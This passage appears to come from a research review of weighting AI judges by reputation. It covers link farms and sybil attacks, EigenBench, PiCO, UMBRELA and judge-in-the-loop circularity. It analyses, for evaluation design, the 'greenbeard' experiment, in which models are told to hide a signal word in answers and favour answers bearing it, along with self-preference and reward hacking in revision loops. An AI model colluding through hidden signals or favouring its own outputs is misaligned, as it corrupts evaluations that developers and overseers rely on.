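On the real queries, SALSA replaced the MSN pages with the Internet Movie Database and film studios, and its top ten for "abortion" had six pro-choice sites and four pro-life ones. But it gets these results by giving up most of the original idea. When its scores depend only on the number of incoming links, it hardly matters whether the endorser is itself well endorsed. SALSA's success suggests that iteration added little useful information in these cases, and that weighting judges by reputation should be shown to help before anyone accepts the risk.

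Counting links doesn't stop duplicate pages from distorting the ranking either. *Downweighting Tightly Knit Communities in World Wide Web Rankings* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2003) tested a different collection of pages for "abortion", in which 106 nearly identical pages all linked to the same irrelevant ones. Amazon shopping pages took eight of the top ten places in HITS and six in SALSA.

To correct this, they counted clusters of similar pages instead of individual pages. They measured the similarity of two hubs as the number of links the hubs share divided by the number of different links across both. The weight of a hub's link to a page then falls with the number of similar hubs that link to the same page, so 106 copies count for little more than one. The Amazon pages scored just over 1.0 by this method, compared with 7.7 to 9.5 for the top ten. The new list was almost entirely on topic,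 but it leaned heavily towards pro-life sites. A second method, which sorted the hubs into explicit clusters, included sites from both sides.

Applied to judges, this method would count a panel of near-identical models as roughly one judge, which seems right because such models share many errors. But good judges also agree with each other. In the earlier example, the eight hubs that link only to X look identical, so the method would count them as one even if eight people had chosen X independently. To distinguish copies from independent judges who agree because they are right, a developer would have to compare their votes on many items, preferably including some with known answers that the judges got wrong.

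### Link farms and fake identities

Tightly knit communities of pages often form for innocent reasons, but spammers also create them deliberately. A link farm is a set of pages created to raise the rank of a target page. Medo calls PageRank robust to link farms because new fake pages have no incoming links, so each has a low score and contributes little. But a spammer can create thousands of these pages, and their combined contribution can be large.

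Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design. All the fake pages link only to the target, and the target links back to them. With k fake pages, no links from outside and N pages on the whole web, the target's score is

(dk + 1) / ((1 + d)N).

At d = 0.85, each fake page adds a little under half of an equal share, 1/N, to the target, so a hundred of them give it about 46 equal shares. More damping doesn't help much, because the farm's score comes from the fallback, which gives every page the same amount. At d = 0.5, the target still has 34 equal shares. Uniform damping limits how far two established models can raise each other, but it rewards anyone who adds more models to the list.

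Spammers can raise their targets' scores further by cooperating. If two farms with a hundred fake pages each remove the links back to those pages and link their targets to each other, both targets rise from 46 equal shares to 86. The farms' total score doesn't increase, but the targets pass it to each other instead of returning it to the fake pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also calculated what happens when ten farms of different sizes join up. If every target links to every other, all ten gain, and the smallest farm gains the most. If the targets form a ring, the largest farm's target scores lower than it would alone.

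These structures can be detected by comparing a group's total score with the score it receives from outside. If the pages mostly pass score to one another, the ratio is high and approaches 1 / (1 − d), or almost 7 at the usual setting of d. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that bloggers who often cite each other produce the same pattern, so the ratio can be used to find mutual endorsement but not to judge whether it is deserved.

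A better test anchors scores to pages known to be good. It calculates PageRank a second time, with random jumps going only to those pages, and flags sites that lose most of their score. In a 2003 index of 31 million sites, it flagged 25,000, about 95% of which were boosted by very large link farms.

The choice of good pages matters because no rule can solve the problem from the votes alone. According to Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Cheng and Friedman proved that fake identities can defeat any symmetric reputation rule. A rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on who endorses whom, so swapping the members' names changes nothing. Intuitively, an attacker can copy the entire network using fake members. The copy and the original have the same pattern of votes, so the top fake member must score as highly as the top real one. HITS, SALSA and PageRank with a uniform fallback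 are all symmetric.

Asymmetric rules treat some members differently from the start, for example by measuring everyone's reputation from the viewpoint of one trusted member. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* notes that Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these rules are safe against fake members ("sybils"). This is probably the most important result in the field for a panel of AI judges, because a developer can produce a slightly altered copy of a model in an afternoon. Someone has to use information from outside the votes to decide which judges to trust, or at least which ones count as separate judges.

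### Where the comparison with AI judges breaks down

The arithmetic of the five-model example holds for any panel in which a model's score sets the weight of its votes. At least one benchmark for language models, EigenBench, calculates scores this way. Mutual favour, near-copies and closed groups have the same effects in these panels as on the web. Two differences make the problem worse for AI judges.

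The votes on the web come largely from people. Lempel and Moran value a link because it is an assessment that the linked page's author doesn't control. PageRank only adds up such assessments, so human judgment enters the ranking through every honest link. In a panel of models, the entries of T are model outputs. If the judges share a preference for long answers, that preference is in every row of T, and no weighting of the rows will remove it.

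The other difference is that links stay fixed while the algorithm runs. The proof that the scores settle relies on multiplying by the same T every time. Website owners respond to rankings, for example by building link farms, but they do this between calculations. When developers train models on the scores, T can change between rounds, and nothing guarantees that the scores will settle, or that they will settle in the same place if the process starts again.

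Suppose a developer retrains C, D and E on the verdicts of A and B, as other developers have trained small judges on GPT-4's. Eventually, each of the three gives A and B 0.9 of its trust between them instead of 0.5. All five judges now give the pair the same share of their trust, so the pair gets 90% of the score with or without iteration. Counting the judges equally, which kept the pair at 66% before the retraining, no longer lowers its share. Damping at 0.85 lowers it to 82.5%, compared with 73% before the retraining.

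Training could also have the opposite effect. If C learns from its low scores and writes better answers, A and B may start to vote for it, which could not happen if the links were fixed. Whether this happens depends on which qualities earn votes. If A and B vote for answers in each other's style, C can get their votes by copying that style.

Scores are also easier to correct when the votes are fixed, because anyone can choose a lower d and run the calculation again. Once training has changed how C, D and E vote, the developer would also need saved copies of the original models or their original votes.

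## Language models that rank one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to real panels of language models to measure traits that have no answer key, such as kindness. The method needs a group of models, a "constitution" that lists criteria for the trait, and a set of scenarios, which are questions or dilemmas. Most of the scenarios came from AskReddit, an online forum for open-ended questions.

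### From answers to scores

Two models answer the same scenario without seeing the criteria. A judge, picked at random from the same group of models, sees the criteria and both answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. The published procedure does not prevent a model from judging its own answer. The judge comments on each answer separately, then picks the better one or declares a tie.

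Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if it picks a different model each time, the pair counts as a tie. Writing the comments first also makes judges less sensitive to order. The small model GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs without that step and 24% with it.

The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model then converts the verdicts into numbers. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and for judges who read the criteria differently. Each model j gets a list of numbers, v_j, that describes its answers on several aspects of the trait. Each judge i gets a list of the same length, u_i, for how much it cares about each aspect. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives u_i · v_j, and s_ij = e^(u_i · v_j) is the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i. When judge i compares models j and k,

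P(j wins) = s_ij / Z, P(k wins) = s_ik / Z, P(tie) = λ_i √(s_ij s_ik) / Z.

Here λ_i measures how readily judge i declares a tie, and Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. A computer searches for the values of u, v and λ that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

The entries of the trust matrix follow from these strengths:

T_ij = (s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_k √(s_ij s_ik)) / D_i.

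The sum Σ_k runs over every model except j, and D_i totals the numerators for all N models, so each row adds up to 1. A model gets credit for its own strength and half of its ties. For example, if a judge has λ = 1 and gives two models strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger one wins 57% of comparisons, loses 14% and ties 29%. Its trust is 57% plus half of 29%, or 71%.

With more models, T_ij is roughly the chance that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all N. EigenTrust starts from equal scores and multiplies by T repeatedly to find the scores t that satisfy t = tT. Chang and colleagues compare this to a rotating office in which each judge appoints the model whose answer it ranks highest as its successor. The score t_j is the share of time model j spends as judge. The basic version has no damping, though a variant mixes in human judgments.

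The published ratings use a scale similar to that of chess ratings, 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j). An equal share gives 1500, and twice an equal share gives about 1620.

A judge's weight is therefore its own score as a contestant. Chang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour does. They admit that this probably depends on the trait. The assumption probably holds for kindness but may not for plain speech.

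### Does the ranking match other evidence?

Chang and colleagues tested the method against the known answers to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and then chose between one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order, judged by their published GPQA scores. This is a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.

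The method was much better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ordering the strong ones. It ranked all of the top nine above the bottom six, but 11 of the 12 pairs it misordered were among the 36 pairs within the top nine. Qwen3-Next came first, although it was fourth by the answer key, and Kimi K2 came eighth instead of third.

This result also gives little evidence about whether weighting judges by score helps. The final weights ran from 4.8% to 7.6%, compared with an equal share of 6.7%, so the weighting moved less than 5% of the total voting power. Chang and colleagues don't report a plain average of the votes, but it would have given nearly the same scores. GPQA is also an easy test of the premise that models that answer well judge well, because choosing between two answers to a chemistry question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. There is no similar reason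 to assume that a model that writes kind answers is good at recognising them.

For kindness, Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. Each person judged eight models' answers on about 50 scenarios and eight criteria. The researchers turned each person's verdicts into a list of trust shares, and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their lists. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, so they suggest that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate each other's.

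The average distance between two people is too low because it includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those zeros it is about 0.366, so by this measure people are closer to the models than to one another. But each human list rests on only about 400 verdicts, and random error adds more to the distance between two human lists than to the distance between a human list and the models' list. The 0.313 distance between people and the models is also not clearly small, since a list that gave all eight models equal trust would be only 0.19 from EigenBench's final kindness scores.

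The scores stayed fairly stable when Chang and colleagues reworded the constitution. Five models each wrote a version of the criteria for conservatism, and no model gained noticeably from being judged by its own.

Adding models to the group changed the order of the ranking in one case. Four models started with ratings of 1564 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 1501 (Grok 4), 1482 (GPT-4.1) and 1424 (DeepSeek v3). Adding Claude 3.5 Haiku changed each of these ratings by at most 2 points. When Claude 4 Sonnet was also added, Grok 4 fell to 1478 and GPT-4.1 rose to 1487, so the two swapped second and third place. Chang and colleagues call the scores relatively stable, which is fair for the ratings but not for the order of models rated this closely.

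EigenBench may be less reliable for checking whether training worked, a use Chang and colleagues propose. They tested a small Llama model other researchers had trained to be "loving", a copy that only had loving instructions in its prompt, the original Llama and three unrelated models. The two loving versions came first and second, at 1579 and 1573, and the original came last. But all six models were also judges, and by those ratings the loving pair held 52% of the voting weight. The pair may have won because they were more loving, or partly because they scored each other's style highly. Using only the other four judges' votes would help distinguish these explanations.

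### The greenbeard test

Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate favouritism. They named the test after an idea from evolutionary biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. A developer could similarly train a model to put a secret signal in its answers and to vote for any answer that contains it. Hiding the models' names from the judges would not prevent this.

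The test started with three ordinary personas of GPT-4.1 Mini: one with no special instructions, one corporate and one Taoist. Chang and colleagues then added as many as five identical "greenbeards", which were told to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and, when judging, to prefer any answer that contained it. If both answers or neither contained the word, the greenbeards were to judge by the constitution.

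The greenbeards' ratings rose rapidly as their number grew. Chang and colleagues report that the original three models were "relatively unaffected", even when the greenbeards were in the majority. But the researchers had rescaled those three models' scores so that they always had the same total. This makes sense for comparing the original models with one another, but it hides any loss they share.

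Suppose the three originals each start with a third of the score, which is a rating of 1500. Two greenbeards then join and take 80% of the score, leaving each original with under 7%. Each original's rating falls to about 1309 on the ordinary scale but stays at 1500 on the pinned scale. "Relatively unaffected" therefore means only that the order of the originals and the gaps between them hardly changed. The originals could still have lost influence as judges and some of their share of the score, and because all the scores add up to 1, any share the greenbeards gained came from them.

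The greenbeards did not always follow the instruction to prefer their own kind. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful prompt, greenbeards would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

In fact, they might not need a majority. Suppose the three ordinary judges spread their trust evenly over all the models, while each greenbeard gives 90% of its trust to greenbeards, including itself:

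| Greenbeards in the group | Equal share | Their share if all judges count equally | Their share if scores set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 41% | 71% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 of 7 | 57% | 76% | 85% |

A single greenbeard, a model that recognizes its own outputs and votes for them, gets most of the score here because each vote for itself gives its next vote more weight. Even if the ordinary judges disliked its odd vocabulary and gave it only a tenth of their trust, it would end up with half of the score. If it always voted for itself, it would be a rank sink and would take the entire score.

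Accidental favouritism is usually much weaker. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured their own family by about 7 percentage points. If two related models among five gave their family 47% of their trust instead of 40%, they would receive about 43% of the score, whether or not each model's judgments were weighted by its own score. Weighting by score is dangerous mainly when a group of models strongly favours itself, as it might if its developer trained it to or if all its members learned from the same judge's verdicts.

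### Learning the weights from consistency

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same premise as EigenBench but finds the reviewers' weights by a search. Models answer open-ended questions, and five randomly chosen models review each pair of answers. A model's score is the sum of the weights of the reviewers that preferred its answers. PiCO searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores, so that high-scoring models also count more as reviewers. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers and repeats the search until 60% of the reviewers are gone.

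Ning and colleagues tested this on 15 models from 2023, whose order they knew from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. A random ranking would put half of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order on average.

| How the reviewers' votes count | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone, average of all 15 | 39 |
| All equally | 24 |
| By the reviewer's true place in the human ranking | 23 |
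| By learned weights, nobody removed | 18 |
| By learned weights, weakest reviewers removed | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 11 |

Ning and colleagues cite the third row as support for the premise because weighting by true ability beat equal weights, but it corrected only one more pair. Most of the gain came from the learned weights and from removing weak reviewers. On all three datasets, the final result was slightly worse than that of GPT-3.5 alone, the strongest model in the group. Still, PiCO came close without any information about which reviewer was best.

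*UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested a multimodal version of peer review on six models. One model writes a question about an image, two others answer it, and the first judges their answers. The program adjusts the weight given to each model's judgments to bring it close to that model's own score. The final scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMStar, a benchmark with human-checked answers, compared with 0.88 for the best single judge, GPT-4o, and 0.73 for unweighted peer review.

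Learned weights account for only part of that improvement. With weights and a simple correctness verdict, the correlation was 0.85. The rest came from extra criteria, including a score from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well text matches an image. None of the six contestants can change how CLIP scores, so it provides a partial outside reference. Wrong verdicts in which a judge favoured its own answer also fell, from 226 to 129. But Zhang and colleagues changed the questions, criteria and weights together, so this drop can't be attributed to the weighting.

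A bloc of similar but mistaken models could cause PiCO to rank models incorrectly. Suppose three models share a mistake and always vote for answers that contain it, while two accurate models always vote for correct ones. If the three get all the weight, they also get the high scores, so weight and score correlate perfectly. The same happens if the two accurate models get all the weight, so PiCO's objective doesn't favor either solution. If the bloc is ahead when PiCO starts removing reviewers, the accurate ones are removed first, and no remaining reviewer votes against the mistake.

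### Estimating how reliable each judge is

A judge's weight does not have to depend on its own answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's reliability from its votes alone, so a judge need not be a contestant. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k (s_i − s_j))),

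where s_i and s_j are the two models' scores and γ_k, which must be positive, is how closely judge k's votes follow differences in score. With γ = 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. In one group of eight judges, the estimates ran from 0.05 to 3.5. For two models whose scores differ by 1, the first of those judges would pick the better model 51% of the time and the second 97%. The method estimates the scores and the γ values together, and votes from a judge with γ near zero have almost no effect.

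On Chatbot Arena data with ten AI judges, this ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human one, compared with 0.970 when all the judges counted equally. Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where most people would have put it at the time. But it scored 0.728 and the runner-up scored 0.725, with wide margins of error, so they were practically tied.

They also ranked models using only six weak judges and two strong ones. Reliability weights raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference was their own method's ranking from the full data, so this shows that the method can reproduce its own ranking from poorer data but doesn't show that the ranking is right.

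Xu and colleagues state that γ measures a judge's agreement with the estimated ranking, not correctness. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the scores and each judge's γ. Earlier sections showed that this is often false for language models, and Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the effect of a mistaken bloc of judges depends on its size. Suppose three judges prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one 90% of the time, and two accurate judges prefer the correct one 90% of the time. In a plain count, the long answer gets 58% of the votes, which at least shows that the judges disagree. The formula's best fit treats the three as reliable and the two as choosing at random, and estimates that reliable judges prefer the long answer 90% of the time. If only two of the five judges were in the bloc, the method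 would ignore them instead. It therefore protects a ranking from a mistaken minority but makes a mistaken majority look more certain. A greenbeard would find the method harder to exploit than EigenBench, because winning votes as a contestant doesn't increase its influence as a judge, but a developer could still add copies until they were the majority.

### Whether scores should set the weights

The best argument for weighting judges by score is that some judges are very bad. In Ning and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, GPT-3.5 as the only judge put 11 pairs in the wrong order, while Alpaca-13B put 73 in the wrong order, which is worse than random. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.88 with the benchmark, and Claude 3 Haiku's only 0.10. A plain average gives bad judges the same weight as good ones. In both tests the strongest judge was also a strong contestant,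 so a model's own score is a useful indicator of how well it judges, and collecting it takes no extra work. PiCO did slightly better than PRE, a method that sets the weights with an exam marked by people (12 wrong pairs against 15).

This argument depends on the judges varying widely in ability. The PiCO models date from 2023, and many could barely do the task. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 were almost equally accurate and shared many of their errors. Weighting can help very little in a panel like that, and it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. A group of judges that strongly favours its own members can also still exploit the weights.

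Equal weights therefore seem the safer default for a panel of current leading models, once any judge that is close to guessing is removed. Weighting by score is easier to defend when the judges vary a lot and when doing the task and judging it take the same skill, as with exam questions. Anyone who weights by score can also publish the unweighted average, which needs no further votes. If a model ranks first only in the weighted version, readers should know which judges put it there.

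## Loops without training: reranking, revision and rewritten judge instructions

A judge's scores can also change what it scores next even when no model is trained. A search engine can sort its results by the judge's grades, or a writing tool can redraft an answer until the judge finds no more faults. Some developers have a second model rewrite the judge's instructions. Researchers can save every version that such a loop produces and score it later with a different method to check whether the outputs improved as the judge's scores rose.

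### Search engines that contain their judge

Much of the evidence comes from search research, where people have graded results by hand for decades. Each year, teams enter search systems in TREC, an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the 2024 retrieval task, 75 systems each ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Human assessors graded passages for 27 queries. UMBRELA, an open-source judge that prompts GPT-4o, also graded passages, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer).

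The usual score for a ranking of passages is nDCG. It divides each passage's grade by log₂(1 + its position), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. To compare two rankings of the systems themselves, researchers use Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose a search system finds passages A, B and C and sorts them by the judge's grades. People grade the passages 3, 2 and 0, while the judge grades them 2, 3 and 0.

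| Order of the results | nDCG by people's grades | nDCG by the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A (the original search) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| B, A, C (sorted by the judge) | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (sorted by people) | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Sorting by the judge's grades produces a real improvement, from 0.65 to 0.91, but the judge's own score of 1.00 overstates it. The judge would also give a lower score to a system that put A first, even though that ordering is better.

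Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested this on the TREC systems. Clarke's team had entered a system built to exploit an AI judge. The system pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 search methods and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the best ones in pairs, and the system ranked the passages mainly by those comparisons. It placed 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades. The team had used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's exact prompt secret may not prevent this kind of exploit.

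Some of the 23-place gap could be chance, because people graded results for only 27 queries. The same team's other entry also suggests that grading passages with a language model is a good way to search. It sorted the organisers' baseline results by an AI judge's grades, which raised the baseline from 9th to 4th place by people's grades and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's.

The exploit would be hard to detect from the overall agreement between UMBRELA and people. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, so if one system moves up 23 places and nothing else changes, only 23 pairs reverse and tau falls by less than 0.02.

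Clarke and Dietz then simulated a year in which every team used UMBRELA. They sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new rankings twice, by UMBRELA and by people. The table shows how well the two sets of scores agreed on the order of the systems.

| Systems compared (best by people's grades) | Tau before sorting | Tau after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
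| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

After sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 when graded by UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when graded by people. The sorting still consistently improved the systems' scores from people.

The −0.40 is the least informative figure in the table, though the most striking. Five systems form only ten pairs, and UMBRELA ordered seven of them wrongly. There is also no figure from before the sorting to compare it with. Among the top 15 and top 20, tau fell by only 0.07, because UMBRELA was already poor at ordering the strongest systems.

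Circular evaluation (scoring a system with the procedure it uses internally) may not explain all of the larger fall among the top 60 either. Giving every system the same final step makes their results more alike, and any two sets of graders will disagree more about the order of systems that are nearly equal. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of circularity. AI judges are often lenient, which could explain part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.72, but a system that sorts by a judge's grades will get a near-perfect score from that judge whenever it has found the passages the judge rates highly.

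### The case for replacing human assessors

Clarke and Dietz were responding to Upadhyay and colleagues, who ran the original comparison and concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones. The comparison supports that conclusion strongly for systems that do not contain the judge. Tau across all the systems was 0.89, and the queries were new, so GPT-4o could not have learned the answers from an old test set. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried having people grade only the passages that UMBRELA had filtered, or correct UMBRELA's grades. Neither method brought the ranking closer to the fully human one, so a little human checking seemed to add work without a clear benefit.

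Other test sets give similar results. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports UMBRELA's tau with human assessors on the five TREC collections from 2019 to 2023. It was between 0.85 and 0.95 on one common measure and between 0.77 and 0.87 on another. The result also doesn't seem to depend on one prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of AI grades for the same passages, made with different models and methods. Many of these sets ranked the systems consistently, even though some gave much higher grades than others.

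Human assessors are also an imperfect standard, because they grade results for other people's queries and have to guess what those people wanted. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for its search engine Bing since late 2022. Its researchers chose a prompt whose labels matched feedback from real searchers, and found that the model did substantially better than outside human judges. A well-chosen AI judge may therefore predict what searchers want better than a human assessor does. Microsoft still regularly checks the model's labels against those of trained people.

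This is a good argument for using an AI judge to compare, say, two keyword search engines. It is much weaker for systems that use the judge's own grades, because few of the TREC 2024 entries did. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that researchers validate AI judges on current systems, then rely on those judges to identify the best future systems. Those future systems are likely to use language models more heavily.

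### Do AI judges favour AI rankers?

A system can benefit from an AI judge's preferences without containing that judge, if its ranking model has similar ones. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They took the top 100 passages that BM25, a classic keyword search method, had found for each query in two older TREC collections. Several language models then reranked the passages, meaning that they put them in a new order. For comparison, the researchers also sorted the passages by the human assessors' grades, the best possible order by that standard. These are some of the nDCG scores on the 43 queries from 2019:

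| Ranking | By people's grades | By Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Reranked by RankT5, a small trained model | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sorted by people's grades | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The human-sorted list scored far higher than the AI rerankers' lists when people graded the results, but lower when Gemini 1.5 Pro graded them. Balog and colleagues call this the first direct evidence of a substantial bias towards rankers built on language models.

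The comparison has a circularity of its own, though, because the human-sorted list was made from the same grades that then put it first. Gemini and the human assessors each preferred lists that followed their own idea of relevance. BM25 is a fairer point of comparison, since it follows neither. By people's grades, reranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash added 0.241 to BM25's score. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's, it added 0.235. On the 2020 queries the two gains were 0.216 and 0.214. The judge was generous to everything, but it did not exaggerate what the AI reranker had contributed. (It had less room to do so near the top of the scale.)

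The relevant bias is therefore against results that people rate highly but language models do not. A search method that found such results would look worse than it is. According to Dietz and colleagues, Ian Soboroff has warned that letting a model write the correct answers sets "that LLM as a ceiling on performance".

The cause is probably that the judge and the AI rankers share a view of which passages answer the query. Unlike in many of the experiments on self-preference, style does not seem to be the cause. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions any higher.

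Meng and colleagues used the same models as both rankers and judges. They had eight published rerankers from three families (monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1) judge relevance, for example by counting every passage a reranker scored above a cut-off as relevant. In roughly 40–50% of the comparisons, these judges agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did. Each judge also tended to rate its own reranker highest, followed by others from the same family.

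The first part of that bias is almost guaranteed. A reranker sorts passages by its own scores, so when it serves as the judge, every passage it counts as relevant is already at the top of its list, and no other order of those passages can score higher. The preferences between model families are more informative. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's rerankers second and put the Rank1 models, which write out their reasoning first, much lower, sometimes close to BM25. These judges still agreed well with people about the full set of TREC entries. The largest monoT5 judge, for example, had a tau of 0.83 to 0.91 on the more favourable measure. A judge can therefore agree well with people across many systems and still be biased when it scores a system that resembles it.

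Old human grades can also be unfair. The Rank1 models also scored poorly by these grades, but in three of the collections, no one had ever graded between 15% and 24% of the passages in the smallest Rank1 model's top tens. For the smaller RankLLaMA model, the share was 4% or less. Assessors only grade passages that the systems of the time found, and the usual scoring counts ungraded passages as irrelevant. No loop can change a fixed set of human grades, but the set becomes less accurate as systems start to find different passages.

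### How a whole leaderboard could drift

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (University of New Hampshire) presents Dietz's argument that a research field could come to exploit an AI judge without intending to. Researchers first check that the judge agrees with people about current systems. Developers then notice that adding the judge's grades to their own systems improves the results, so they do it. The next year's leaderboard compares systems that nearly all contain the judge, and their scores depend increasingly on how closely they follow it. Because the scores look good, nobody repeats the original check, and more developers adopt the judge.

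The page illustrates this with the joking example of defining the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine. An AI judge creates the same circularity, but it is much harder to see because the judge's definition of relevance is usually close to ours. A developer may not know it is there. Dietz and colleagues note that a system can pick up the judge's preferences through its training data or a shared method, even when the teams behind the system and the judge have never worked together.

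A leaderboard affects AI systems through developers, who read its scores before deciding what to build. Replacing those scores with random numbers would therefore change next year's entries. Because this loop depends on developers' decisions, it is slow, at perhaps one round a year, and people have a chance to interrupt it.

There is good evidence that AI judges agree with people about ordinary systems, and that using a judge inside a system improves it. The claim that leaderboards will drift as a result is a prediction, supported mainly by the UMBRELA simulation, in which every system adopted the same judge at once and used it as the final step. The University of New Hampshire gives no measurements of a real leaderboard drifting over several years. If teams adopt different judges, or use them only early in the search, the drift could be much slower than the simulation suggests.

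The page explains more convincingly why a better judge would not solve the problem. Developers can copy whatever an evaluator uses into a system, including a panel of several judges or a set of varied prompts. The page makes an exception for human judgment, but this holds only for new judgments, since several teams in Rahmani and colleagues' study had trained their models on old human grades from TREC. The proposed remedy is therefore to collect new human grades on each year's entries.

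### Revising an answer until the judge approves

A reranker can only reorder existing passages, whereas a revision loop uses the judge's comments to write new text, so revision can introduce errors as well as remove them.

In a 2024 study, Pan and colleagues had a model revise essays according to its own evaluations, and the model's scores drifted away from those of human readers. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. It happened without any training and required only that the model have access to its last score and be able to revise again.

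Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a task with a known right answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was given a picture of a table and wrote web page code to reproduce it. The same model then compared the result with the picture, scored it from 0 to 100, and listed any errors. It used this list to write the next version, until there were eight versions of each table. A program compared every version with the correct table and gave it a similarity score from 0 to 1. The model never received these similarity scores, either as generator or as judge.

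Kim ran this on 476 tables from companies' annual reports (the FinTabNet dataset) and 272 from a wider mix of documents (OmniDocBench). Revision lowered the average score for the financial tables from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. The average for the other set was almost unchanged because losses on 26% of the tables roughly offset gains on 21%.

The judge might still have been useful if it could pick out the best of the eight versions. Usually it could not:

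| Version kept | Change from the first version, FinTabNet | Change from the first version, OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's favourite (the earliest if tied) | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| The judge's favourite (the latest if tied) | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| One chosen at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| The last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| The best by the correct answer | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Much of the difficulty came from the judge giving so many versions the same score. When two versions of a table differed, it scored them equally 49% of the time on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. Ties were common even when one version was clearly better.

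The rule for breaking ties therefore mattered a lot. On FinTabNet, choosing the earliest of the tied versions beat a random choice, but Kim found that this rule did about as well when the judge's scores carried no information. Quality fell with each revision, so any rule that favoured early versions would have looked good. Kim also tried judges from other companies on 75 to 143 of the financial tables, and they too did no better than chance. On OmniDocBench, the original judge recovered between a fifth and just over a quarter of the possible gain.

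In one case, bad advice from the judge led to damage: it objected to a section label that was in the correct cell, and the generator turned the label into a heading across the whole table. But the instruction to improve was enough to make the generator alter things that were already right. When Kim removed the judge's comments and only told the generator to improve its last version, the average loss on 99 tables was the same as with the comments. Without comments, telling the generator to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed an error cut the share of financial tables with severe damage from 3.6% to 0.8%.

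Some of the "damage" is a matter of convention, because a heading across the whole table may suit a reader well, and nobody asked people which version they preferred. The average loss did not recur when Kim later repeated part of the experiment. The effect also depended on the generator. Among five others that Kim tried on 100 tables each, the loop raised one model's score by about 0.09 and lowered another's by about 0.06. The model that gained had made poor first drafts, so there were more errors to fix and less correct work to damage.

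Judges do not always select this badly. Kim cites an experiment by Landesberg in which a judge recovered 21% of the possible gain when it graded answers one at a time and 61% when it compared them in pairs. In Kim's own experiment, comparing pairs did not help.

### When the judge cannot see what matters

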